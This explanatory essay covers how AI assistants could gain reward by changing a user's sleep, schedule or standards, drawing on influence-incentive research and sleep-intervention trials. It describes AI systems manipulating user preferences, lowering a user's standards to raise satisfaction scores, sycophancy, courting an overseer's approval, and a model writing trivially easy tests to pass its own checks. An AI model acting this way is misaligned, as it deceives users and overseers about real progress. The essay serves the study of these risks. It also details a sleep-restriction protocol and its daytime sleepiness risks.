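# When an AI reaches a user's goal by changing the user's state or schedule

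## Changing the task or changing the person

People ask AI systems for answers, but also for results such as a higher exam mark, better health or a calmer week. Many of these results depend partly on how long the user sleeps, how she spends her evenings, what mood she is in and what she counts as a good result. An assistant that talks to her daily and manages her calendar can change each of these. AI safety researchers study influence incentives, which are situations in which a system scores better by changing its user than by leaving her as she would otherwise have been. The user may welcome the change or have asked for it, but she may also object strongly if she notices it.

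A student asks an assistant to raise her mark in an exam six weeks away. The assistant can give her better lessons. It can also move her bedtime, clear her evenings, or persuade her to accept a lower mark. The outcome can mean either the result she asked for or the measure that scores the AI. These are usually the same, but here they can differ. Persuading her to accept a lower mark doesn't raise her mark, so it counts as success only if the assistant's score depends on something like her reported satisfaction.

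### What the assistant could change

A lever is a feature of the person or her circumstances that an AI can change to bring about the outcome. One lever is the student's sleep, including when she goes to bed, how long she sleeps and how regular her nights are. Another is her routine and surroundings, including her calendar, her study hours and the notifications on her phone. A third is her mood and beliefs, such as how anxious the exam makes her and how good she thinks she is at the subject. The fourth is her wants and standards, meaning what she is aiming for and what mark would be good enough. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) group preferences, beliefs and emotions as a person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what an AI does. It is useful to separate the student's mood from her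 standards, because a pep talk can improve her mood without changing the mark she is aiming for.

Trials with real students suggest that both lessons and sleep can affect academic results. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested lessons by giving 2,383 students a test modelled on the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school, before and after an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor or an hour of unrelated videos. The second test had new questions. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27, and human tutors did about equally well. The second test came in the same session, so the trial did not measure how much of the gain would last six weeks.

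Giuntella, Saccardo and Sadoff (2025), in *Sleep*, tried to change bedtimes instead, in an experiment with 1,149 University of Pittsburgh students. For four weeks they sent some students bedtime reminders and paid them $4.75 for every weeknight they slept at least seven hours. Those students slept about 19 minutes longer a night than they otherwise would have, and their grades for the semester rose by 0.075 to 0.088 grade points, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Their total study time did not change, and their screen time fell by about as much as their sleep rose.

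The scheme cost about $112 a student. Giuntella and colleagues compare this with programmes that pay students directly for good grades, which cost about $460 a student each semester and raise grades by about half as much. A person or an AI looking for the cheapest way to raise grades would therefore pay for sleep before paying for grades. It is unclear whether sleep would also beat lessons, since one trial measured grades over a semester and the other measured answers an hour later. But an assistant scored on the student's mark has a plausible reason to use both.

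### Why "the person" and "the world" is the wrong line

If an assistant could work on the task but not change the person, it could do a student's homework but not teach her, because a lesson works by changing the student's knowledge and habits. The six points in the tutoring trial measured a change in what people could do without a tutor.

If the AI did her homework, that would change her too. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar preloaded with the solutions, and then removed the sidebar without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for people who had worked alone. Part of that gap may be an artefact of excluding participants who solved too few of the early problems, since some weak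 participants met that threshold only with the AI's help. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand without AI and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%. People who had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this last difference may partly reflect differences between them that existed before the experiment.

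Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain where Liu and colleagues found a loss. In their experiment, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some with AI and some without. Those with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. So the direction of the change seems to depend a good deal on how people use the tool. Six weeks with an assistant will probably change the student somehow, and a designer who wants to help her without changing her will rarely be able to.

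The rule also goes wrong in the other direction, by allowing changes to the world that the user may object to. Clearing her evenings changes only her calendar, which is surely part of the world, but she may mind losing choir practice and dinner with her sister far more than she minds learning some algebra.

It is more useful to ask which changes the student asked for. A student who asks for a higher mark has in effect asked to know more by the day of the exam, but she has said nothing about her bedtime. She might well agree to an earlier one, and the assistant could find out by suggesting it. The students in the Pittsburgh trial knew about the seven-hour sleep goal and chose their own bedtime routines. But an assistant could get a student to bed just as early without mentioning sleep, for instance by making its lessons duller after ten o'clock.

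### Three cases

Sometimes the user asks for help changing their own state or schedule. If the student had asked for a sleep coach, moving her bedtime would be the assistant's whole job. Her request would still not permit every method. She would have agreed to something like a reminder that it is eleven o'clock, but not to being frightened with stories about insomnia.

In other cases, the AI fulfils a request by making a change the user didn't ask for. The student asked for a higher mark, and the assistant brings her bedtime forward because rested students do better. Her mark rises, and she may be pleased when she learns why. She may also have lost something the mark doesn't measure, such as late calls with a friend abroad. Whom the change serves also matters. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on the risks of AI systems that act for people, compares an agent that tells someone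 to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk with one that gives the same nudge mainly to meet an insurer's compliance target. The paper treats the first nudge as support and the second as possibly exploitative manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a related distinction between influence that works without a person's full awareness and persuasion by honest argument. The moral and legal tests build on distinctions of this kind.

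In the remaining case, the score rises only because the student's standard dropped. She wanted 75 at the start and is content with 60 at the end of the six weeks. She knows no more than before, yet an assistant scored on her satisfaction has done well. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. So the assistant supports her unhealthy eating, and Alice ends up truly satisfied.

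Alice's case is hard because she endorses the result. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the Alice who made the request might find the outcome horrifying, and it is not obvious whether the earlier or the later Alice should have authority over the assistant. A lowered standard is also not always a loss, since a student who is making herself ill over the difference between 90 and 95 might ask for help caring less about it. The three cases classify changes by how they relate to a request, so the same kind of change can fall under different cases.

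### Means, side effects and other terms

A change is a means if the AI makes it because it helps the outcome, and a side effect if it merely happens along the way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test. If another action were guaranteed to bring about the same change, would it be just as good for the agent? If so, the change is a means. In the paper's example, a woman waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow without water, so she waters them to make them grow. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, and destroys a neighbour's car in the process, would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

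Suppose the assistant cuts the student's lessons short at half past ten. If a longer lesson that led to the same early night would score just as well, the early night was a means. If a lesson overruns and she goes to bed late, her lost sleep is a side effect, because the assistant gains nothing from it. The weaker unaided performance that Liu and colleagues found also looks like a side effect, because nothing in the experiment rewarded GPT-5 for making people worse at fractions.

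An AI's pushing users to change their state or schedule is therefore weak evidence that it has an incentive to do so. In May, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that Anthropic's chatbot Claude kept telling people to go to bed unasked, in one user's experience at 8:30 in the morning. Some users suspected a scheme to save computing power. An Anthropic employee called it a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix, and outside experts suggested that the model was repeating patterns from its training text. Nobody identified a goal that the users' sleep would have served, and telling someone to go to bed in the morning would be a poor way to achieve almost any goal.

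A mediated effect is the part of an action's effect on the outcome that passes through a given variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who puts a lecture online, which changes attendance and, in turn, test results. The effect mediated by attendance is the change in test results that would occur if the lecture stayed in the lecture hall but attendance shifted as if it had gone online. Suppose a late lesson adds four marks to the student's result through what it teaches and takes away one through lost sleep. The total effect is three marks, and the effect mediated by sleep is minus one.

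The natural baseline is how the person's state would have developed without the AI's influence, which may differ from the state they started in. If the student's bedtime would have drifted from eleven to one as the exam approached, then the baseline in the last week is one o'clock, and an assistant that kept her bedtime at eleven has moved it by two hours. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, set the baseline by choosing a default action and working out what would have happened under it. Choosing the default takes some judgement, because an assistant that stays silent and one that teaches but never mentions sleep would lead to different bedtimes.

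Two further terms come from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions and software adjusts it towards those that score well. The reward is the score, for example one point for every mark the student gains on a weekly practice test. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action based on what it observes, for example "if she repeats a mistake, set an easier problem". Training favours the policy that earns the most reward. If the only reward is the student's weekly satisfaction rating, a policy that lowers her standards can score as well as one that teaches her.

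### Early statements of the problem

In the encyclopedia entry *User manipulation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this general worry about artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to do most of what people can do. He argued that if any of the system's goals involves steps that interact with its users, then by default it has an instrumental incentive to "optimize" them too, because changing them helps it achieve something else. Even a system that faithfully follows instructions would predict more success in futures where it receives easier instructions.

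A companion entry, Yudkowsky's *User maximization*, last edited in March 2016, traces the problem to the objective. If a designer tells the AI to maximise the probability that the user's instructions are carried out, and the formula treats those instructions as a variable, the AI can raise that probability by getting the user to ask for something easier. Treating the instructions as a constant removes that gain. For example, if the student's assistant recorded her target of 75 on the first day and kept it fixed, it would gain nothing by talking her down to 60. It could still gain by changing her bedtime, though, because sleep affects whether she reaches 75. Both entries present arguments about how an ideal optimiser would behave, and neither reports an experiment.

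In his book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell observes that a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees, learns to change its environment, the user's mind, to increase its reward. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes this passage. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) had already counted the user's behaviour as part of a software agent's environment. A recommender can increase its reward by making its users' preferences more predictable, so that it can more easily guess what they will click.

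Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) explain that Russell's concern applies specifically to recommenders that treat their choices as a sequence and learn by reinforcement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that optimising over a long horizon gives a system a direct incentive to shift preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. An assistant that picks tonight's exercise only to please the student tonight has little to gain from a dispiriting talk about realistic expectations. If its reward adds up her satisfaction over six weeks, the talk may lower that reward in the first week but make up for it over the other five.

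## When an AI gains by changing its user

An assistant gains by changing its user only if its actions can change her and that change affects its score. A designer can check for this before training by drawing a causal influence diagram, which maps the AI's decisions, what they affect and what its score depends on. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) works out which incentives such a diagram allows.

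### Following the arrows

One node in the diagram stands for the AI's decision, one or more for its score, and the rest for features of the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. In the student's case, arrows run from the assistant's decision to her knowledge, her sleep and her schedule, and from each of those to her exam mark. Another arrow runs from the decision to her friendship with the friend she calls late at night, but no arrow runs from the friendship to her mark.

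A control incentive on a variable means, roughly, that the AI can use the variable to affect its score. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows one only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score. The user's knowledge, sleep and schedule all lie on such a path, but her friendship does not, so any harm to it is a side effect. The path also has to start at the decision. In an extended version of their lecture example, Carey and colleagues include student illness, which lowers attendance and so affects test results. Putting a lecture online doesn't stop anyone from falling ill, so there is no control incentive on illness, even though the lecturer would like to control it.

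Without a path, the incentive can't exist, because changing the variable can't affect the score. A path makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it. Everitt and colleagues show that for any diagram with such a path, one can choose numbers that create the incentive, but the real numbers may not. The test also works only if the designer has drawn the arrows correctly. It doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger, since that depends on how large the effects are.

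The table below lists four actions the student's assistant could take. The numbers are invented, and each is the gain or loss in exam marks through one route.

| Action (invented figures) | Through knowledge | Through sleep | Through schedule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lessons | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Late lessons | 7 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| Earlier bedtime | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cleared evenings | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

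The assistant picks one action, and that action's effects on her mark add up. If its only score is her mark, it clears her evenings. The table leaves out choir practice and dinner with her sister, so losing them doesn't lower the assistant's score. If it couldn't access her calendar, it would move her bedtime, and it would teach her only if it could do neither. The route through sleep can also work in her favour. An assistant that could only give lessons would choose the short ones, because the late ones add 2 more marks through knowledge but lose 3 through sleep.

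Under the formal definition, an AI can have a control incentive on a variable that its best action leaves unchanged. The definition compares the expected score under an optimal policy with the expected score if one variable took the value it would have had under some other action, while the chosen action's other effects stayed the same. If the two scores differ for every optimal policy, there is a control incentive on that variable. Here, the best action is clearing her evenings, which gains 9 marks. If her schedule stayed as it would be under short lessons, the gain would fall to 0, so there is a control incentive on her schedule. If her evenings were cleared and she also slept as she would with an earlier bedtime, the gain would rise to 15, so there is a control incentive on her sleep too, even though clearing her evenings doesn't change it. The assistant would gain from being able to set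 her sleep separately, but it can take only one action, and clearing her evenings gains more than changing her sleep.

An AI can therefore have a control incentive without acting on it. Intention, as Ward and colleagues define it, requires the same kind of path but is narrower. An assistant that clears the student's evenings to raise her mark intends the change to her schedule but not any change to her sleep, because it makes none. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise the system's score, revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough training and capacity, and pursued if the system actually does it. The incentive to clear the student's evenings could be present in the table but hidden from an assistant whose training included no examples of what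 happens when evenings are free.

Designers can also use the diagram to change the score. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender that earns reward for clicks. Posts change the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks, so the diagram has a path from posts to clicks through her opinions. They suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts she would have made with her original opinions, so that it earns nothing by changing them. This works only if the model's predictions don't already reflect the effects of earlier posts, and one way to avoid that is to train it on posts offered individually.

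Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies, which are variables that tend to move together. Suppose the assistant earns points when the student switches off her phone at ten, and her bedtime does not affect its score. The assistant then has no control incentive on her bedtime. But if she goes to bed whenever the phone is off, the assistant will change her bedtime as reliably as if it had that incentive.

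### When the user's standards can move

In the table, a mark has the same value whatever happens to the student. If the assistant is scored on her satisfaction instead, that value can change, because the assistant can change how she judges the result. Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, to describe such cases. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores each step.

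Their dynamic-reward version, the DR-MDP, has five parts:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set Θ of cognitive states that the person can be in
- a set A of actions
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a, taken in state s while the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′
- a reward function R(s, a, s′; θ) for each θ in Θ

The set Θ is new, and the last two parts now depend on it. The AI's action can change θ as well as s, and the same event can earn a different reward depending on θ. For example, a student who wants 75 would be disappointed with a practice score of 62, while one who would settle for 60 would be pleased with it.

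The model doesn't specify whose evaluation should count. One option is real-time reward, which scores each step according to the person's cognitive state at that step and takes the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) over all steps t. Carroll and colleagues, who compare eight objectives including this one, argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect already use it, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A designer could include the student's standards in the description of the world and go back to an ordinary decision process. The system could then predict how her standards will change, but someone would still have to decide which standards to use for scoring.

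The natural baseline now has an exact definition. Let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing. The baseline is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states, P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀), that results from following π₀. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy moves the person off her natural path. If even one optimal policy leaves her on that path, there is no influence incentive, although training might still produce one that moves her off it.

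Unlike a control incentive, an influence incentive can arise from a side effect. As an extreme case, Carroll and colleagues describe an AI that earns reward only for acting as randomly as possible. It gains nothing from changing anyone, but if random behaviour shifts people's preferences, successful training will shift them. Similarly, if every lesson plan that maximises the student's mark also leaves her more anxious than she would have been, there is an influence incentive on her anxiety, even if anxiety doesn't affect her mark. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because it is hard to guarantee that side effects will be harmless. The path test is better for identifying what the AI would use as a tool, and the baseline comparison is better for predicting what will happen to the person.

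Neither definition says whether the influence is bad. A tutor who changes what a student finds interesting has influenced her in exactly this sense.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI chooses at each step whether to show its one user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives a step 10 points if the AI does nothing and −100 if it shows him the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives a step 100 points if the AI shows him the theories and −100 if it does nothing.

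Under real-time reward, the first influencing step loses 100 points because Bob hasn't changed yet when he evaluates it. Each later influencing step earns 100. Over H steps, influencing Bob at every step earns 100(H − 1) − 100 points, and doing nothing earns 10H. Over two steps, influence earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so influence scores higher from three steps on. Over ten steps, influence earns 800 and doing nothing earns 100.

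Real-time reward can also favor influence that many people would welcome, as Carroll and colleagues show in a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She dislikes the first nudge as much as Bob dislikes his first conspiracy theory. Once she has more energy, she wants the nudges, and would want them even for times when she is tired. Many people would object to the conspiracy theories but not the trainer, yet the rewards and transition rule are identical in both cases. A designer therefore needs other information to decide which influence to allow, such as what Diana agreed to when she signed up.

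A defender of real-time reward could accept the result for Bob too, arguing that if the numbers are right, Bob ends up with more of what he values, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist is the correct choice. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up Bob's evaluations over time and measure both versions of him on the same scale. The original Bob could object that −100 is too mild for decades as a conspiracy theorist, and ask for a penalty that grows with the number of steps. The later Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the adjustments would never end.

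They also give a case in which maximizing real-time reward goes against the preferences of both versions of a person. In the original state, doing nothing earns 5 and influence earns 0. In the influenced state, doing nothing earns 25 and influence earns 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone by 5 points, but the influenced version scores everything higher, so the AI influences the person at every step except the last. A student with lower standards might also rate everything higher. She could prefer lessons to discouraging talks at either standard, and an assistant that maximizes the sum of her ratings could still give her the talks. I find this case more troubling for real-time reward than Bob's, because here not even the later self is glad of the influence.

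### How the horizon changes the incentive

Bob's case depends on the horizon, meaning the number of steps over which the AI adds up its reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and an irreversible change. If the AI can earn more per step in the long run from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then with a long enough horizon, every optimal policy under real-time reward changes the person. The AI loses reward once to make the change but keeps earning extra reward afterward, so even a small gain per step eventually outweighs a large initial loss. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers when the AI does nothing, but the same arithmetic applies.

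The student's six weeks could be just long enough for the assistant to gain from a talk about realistic expectations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the talk loses the assistant 12 satisfaction points in the first week and gains it 3 in each later week. The assistant would break even after five weeks and be 3 points ahead after six.

A longer horizon affects influence in three ways. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system trained over three steps cannot learn a plan that takes ten. It also gives slow influence time to make up for its early losses, as with Bob. But it can discourage influence, because the score then includes losses that come later.

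How far ahead a recommender plans can affect whether it serves clickbait. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a misleading headline gets a higher reward than ordinary news at first, but it disillusions the user, who then gives lower rewards. A recommender that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait to a user who still trusts it, because it doesn't count the later loss, while one that always plans at least two steps ahead serves news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Longer horizons could also make a recommender better at forming addictive habits, which take longer to build, though Carroll and colleagues leave open whether real recommenders have learned to do this.

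There may be no safe direction to move the horizon. In another of their constructed cases, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, earns 9 in the third, and earns one point less in each step after that. Influence is the better choice for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse choice for any other length. A designer who found the problem at ten steps could fix it by shortening or lengthening the horizon enough, but one who started at four steps and lengthened the horizon as a precaution could create it.

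### Why short-sighted training is no general cure

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove in *MONA* that an agent trained only on the current step's reward has no incentive to control later states or rewards. To let such an agent work towards long-term goals, they add an overseer who judges in advance how useful each action will be. The student's assistant would be rewarded when a teacher approved tonight's plan, whatever mark the student later received.

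One experiment tested the short-sighted method on a language model that first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write trivially easy tests, much as an assistant might lower a student's standard and then meet it. With the short-sighted method, the model scored lower on its own tests but did better on high-quality tests it never saw.

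The method cannot stop influence that brings the agent reward within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. The method also leaves the agent with an incentive to win over the overseer, who may approve a plan because it sounds good.

Much of the training behind today's chatbots already favours short-term results. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that language models should serve users' well-being, says that training on people's immediate preferences favours agreement and validation even when these lead to worse results later. It cites a press account of a user whose sleep and eating deteriorated as a late-night chat grew into days of continuous engagement. One account can't show that the training caused this, but a system optimized only for its next reply would have had no incentive to take the lost sleep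 into account. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes feeding measures of users' long-term outcomes back into training. Training would then account for harms such as lost sleep, but it would also give the system new incentives to influence whatever the measures record.

A system can also be less short-sighted than its designers think. Krueger and colleagues built a game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent that cares only about the current round should never cooperate, and with simple training it almost never did. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the resulting agents cooperated, because agents that happened to cooperate had collected more points and survived. A company could make the same mistake by running twenty versions of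 a study assistant, each trained only to please the student tonight, and keeping those with the happiest students at the end of term. It would then select any version that happened to make its students happier by lowering their standards.

In a simulated news recommender, the same selection made users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner between environments, so it could not benefit from the changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple games but failed in the recommender.

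Long-term measures can also lead a system that makes one choice at a time to act as if it were planning ahead. Around 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's session would last and picking the video with the longest prediction. The predictions were based on sessions that earlier versions of the system had shaped. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining the predictor and choosing the top prediction, the system can approach the policy that long-horizon training would have found. They caution that this requires accurate predictions, and that real recommenders face changing users and apply further filters.

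Finally, a short horizon removes good influence along with bad. Teaching a student a difficult subject takes many steps and often lowers her satisfaction at first, so an assistant that optimizes only for tonight's rating may never learn to do it. An overseer who approves long-term plans can restore some of that ability, but must then judge the plans well. An overseer who asks only whether a plan will raise the student's mark will approve a plan to clear her evenings.

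## Sleep as a route to other outcomes

The same overseer would probably approve a plan to change the student's sleep, and that plan would have more support from trials. Sleep affects grades, mood, anxiety and other outcomes, so an AI scored on any of these could have a control incentive on sleep. Sleep is also easy to influence. A wristband can estimate how long someone slept, software can deliver the standard treatment for insomnia without a therapist, and few people object to advice about rest.

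Employers already try to make workers more productive by improving their sleep. Kawata, Kuroda and Owan (2023) tested this approach in *The impact of a mobile app-based corporate sleep health improvement program on productivity*. They randomly assigned volunteers at a manufacturing company to a control group or to a three-month programme of sleep sensors and weekly advice.

### How much better sleep helps

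The largest body of evidence concerns mental health. *Improving sleep quality leads to better mental health* (Scott, Webb and colleagues, 2021) pooled 65 randomized trials with 8,608 participants. It included a trial only if the treatment improved sleep more than the comparison did and its researchers measured mental health afterwards. Most of the treatments were forms of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia (CBT-I), a package that changes people's habits and beliefs about sleep.

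Scott and colleagues report effects as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. A negative value means fewer symptoms in the treated group. The effect was −0.53 for all mental health measures combined, −0.63 for depression, −0.51 for anxiety and −0.42 for stress.

Treatments that improved sleep more also improved mental health more. In 31 further comparisons where the treatment had not clearly improved sleep, the effect on mental health was only −0.12. Both patterns suggest that better sleep caused much of the improvement in mental health, although trials with more committed participants might also produce larger gains in both.

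An assistant that tries to improve someone's sleep should expect a smaller effect than −0.53. Scott and colleagues left out trials that failed to improve sleep, so they estimated the benefit when sleep improves, which is larger than the average benefit of trying to improve it. Correcting for unpublished trials reduced the effect to −0.35. The effect was −0.34 for treatments that people worked through on their own and −0.63 for treatments with a clinician. In trials that followed people for six months or more, the effect was −0.18, and sleep also improved less.

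*Sleep and Circadian Interventions to Improve Athletes' Mental Health, Mood and Well-Being* (Walsh, Leota and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer pooled analysis of 49 trials of drug-free sleep treatments, which found an effect on depression of −0.41 in the general population and −0.81 in clinical groups. For university students, the paper cites effects of −0.30 on depression and −0.23 on anxiety. An AI that learned from these results would therefore gain most by improving the sleep of people who are already unwell.

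### The OASIS trial

In *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)*, Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues (2017) treated insomnia to test whether this would reduce paranoia and hallucinations, which many people experience in mild forms. They suspected that poor sleep contributes to both.

The trial recruited 3,755 students with insomnia at 26 UK universities, mostly by email. A computer randomly assigned 1,891 of them to Sleepio, an online CBT-I course, and 1,864 to usual care, which probably meant little or no treatment. Sleepio has six sessions of about 20 minutes, released weekly, in which an animated therapist adapts its advice to the student's sleep diary. The course teaches students to relax, to question unrealistic expectations about sleep, and to get up if they lie awake for 15 to 20 minutes. From the third session, it also limits their time in bed. The students answered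 questionnaires at the start and after 3, 10 and 22 weeks.

At ten weeks, 62% of the treated students who responded no longer scored in the insomnia range, compared with 29% of those not given the therapy. The therapy reduced insomnia by 1.11 standard deviations, depression by 0.48, hallucinations by 0.24 and paranoia by 0.19. These improvements largely held at 22 weeks.

Freeman and colleagues then estimated the effect mediated by sleep, using three statistical models:

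- One estimated the therapy's total effect on paranoia, a fall of 2.27 points on a scale from 16 to 80.
- Another confirmed that the therapy reduced insomnia.
- The last predicted paranoia from both the therapy and the student's insomnia score, which in effect compares treated and untreated students who sleep equally well. Here the therapy lowered paranoia by only 0.97 points.

The direct effect was 0.97 points, and the effect through sleep was 1.31 points, or 58% of the total. For hallucinations, the share through sleep was 39%.

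These shares are less certain than the total effects. Freeman and colleagues measured insomnia and paranoia together at week 10, so some students may have slept better because they felt less paranoid. When the researchers used insomnia at week 3 to explain symptoms at week 10, the shares fell to 30% for paranoia and 21% for hallucinations. Early changes in either symptom explained less than 4% of the later improvement in sleep, which supports the researchers' account. But they randomized only who received the therapy. If a student's workload eased, she might sleep better and feel less suspicious for that reason alone, and the analysis would wrongly attribute the drop in suspicion to better sleep.

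Half the students stopped answering questionnaires during the trial, and more of these dropouts were in the treated group. The main results held when the researchers assumed that the missing treated students had done somewhat worse. Only 36% of the treated group reached the third session, so most never got to the part of the treatment that limited their time in bed.

### How sleep restriction works

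That limit is called sleep restriction. People with insomnia often lie awake for hours, and a shorter time in bed builds up their need for sleep until they sleep more soundly. *Physiological Markers of Arousal Change with Psychological Treatment for Insomnia* describes a typical version, which runs as follows:

1. The patient keeps a sleep diary, and the therapist uses it to work out how long she actually sleeps.
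2. The therapist sets a "sleep window", the time she may spend in bed, close to that average but no shorter than five hours.
3. They fix a time to get up and count back to the earliest bedtime. She goes to bed after that time, and only if she feels sleepy.
4. Each week, the therapist divides her time asleep by her time in bed to get her sleep efficiency. At 90% or more, the window grows by 15 minutes. Below 85%, it shrinks by 15 minutes. Otherwise it stays the same.

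She also avoids naps, except for up to 20 minutes if she becomes extremely sleepy.

Suppose the student from the earlier sections has insomnia and sleeps five and a half of the eight hours she spends in bed, a sleep efficiency of 69%. With a window of five and a half hours and an alarm at seven, she can't go to bed before half past one. If she then sleeps for five of those hours, her efficiency is 91%, and the next week she may go to bed at a quarter past one. Even if she gained 15 minutes every week, her window would take six weeks to reach seven hours, and by then she would be sitting her exam.

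### The sleepy weeks

Many CBT-I patients become sleepier during the day before they get better. *Analysis of the correlation between the degree of sleepiness and the therapeutic effect* (Che, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined records from 2,271 patients who used a CBT-I app at a sleep clinic in Hangzhou. Average sleepiness peaked at week 2, returned to its starting level by week 12 and was below it at week 16. Of the 1,333 patients compared at week 2, 47% had become sleepier.

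By week 16, those patients' scores for poor sleep had fallen by 40%, against 30% for the rest. Perhaps they followed the schedule more strictly, which would explain both their sleepiness and their greater improvement, but the records aren't enough to tell. The study had no untreated group, and many patients missed some assessments.

Che and colleagues call the sleepiness an adaptation rather than an "adverse effect". That may be a fair account of what it means for the treatment, but a patient could still fall asleep while driving in week 2, even if she would be sleeping well by week 16.

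In *Heterogeneous daily vigilance responses during supervised in-lab CBT-I in insomnia*, Zhang and Khatami (2026) studied 56 patients with insomnia who spent two weeks at a Swiss clinic, with five to six hours in bed a night. On ten working days, the patients rated their sleepiness and took an afternoon reaction-time test. Neither measure changed systematically across the group, and the patients reported better sleep. Individual results differed widely, however, with reactions slowing in 26 patients and speeding up in 19.

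Zhang and Khatami suggest that patients in earlier home studies may have followed the schedule less closely. Two weeks at a clinic may also be easier on a tired person than two weeks of lectures or work. In an experiment from *The impact of sleep loss on sustained and transient attention*, participants reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention after about five hours' sleep than after nearly eight.

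Whether an AI's score reflects daytime sleepiness depends on what the designer measures and when. OASIS did not track sleepiness as a separate outcome. It counted only deaths, suicide attempts, serious violence, admissions to secure units and formal complaints as adverse events, so it would not have counted a student dozing through a month of lectures. Students' ability to function day to day had improved by week 10, but they completed no questionnaires between weeks 3 and 10, when those who had started sleep restriction might have been sleepiest.

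An AI scored on the user's mood after 16 weeks would get credit for the improvement but no penalty for making the user sleepy in the weeks before. If it learned from data like those in Hangzhou, it might favour schedules that made people sleepier early on. A score based on an exam in week 6 would give it some reason to avoid sleep restriction, because a tired student may do badly, but that score would still leave out the risk of her driving home tired.

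### Who needs screening first

For some people, those weeks are risky as well as uncomfortable. Sweetman, Reynolds and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of high-risk sleep apnea on treatment-response*, tested a digital CBT-I programme. They excluded, among others, people who drove for a living, worked shifts, had already had a crash caused by sleepiness, or had epilepsy, bipolar disorder or severe daytime sleepiness. They screened 87 people with at least moderate insomnia and excluded 25.

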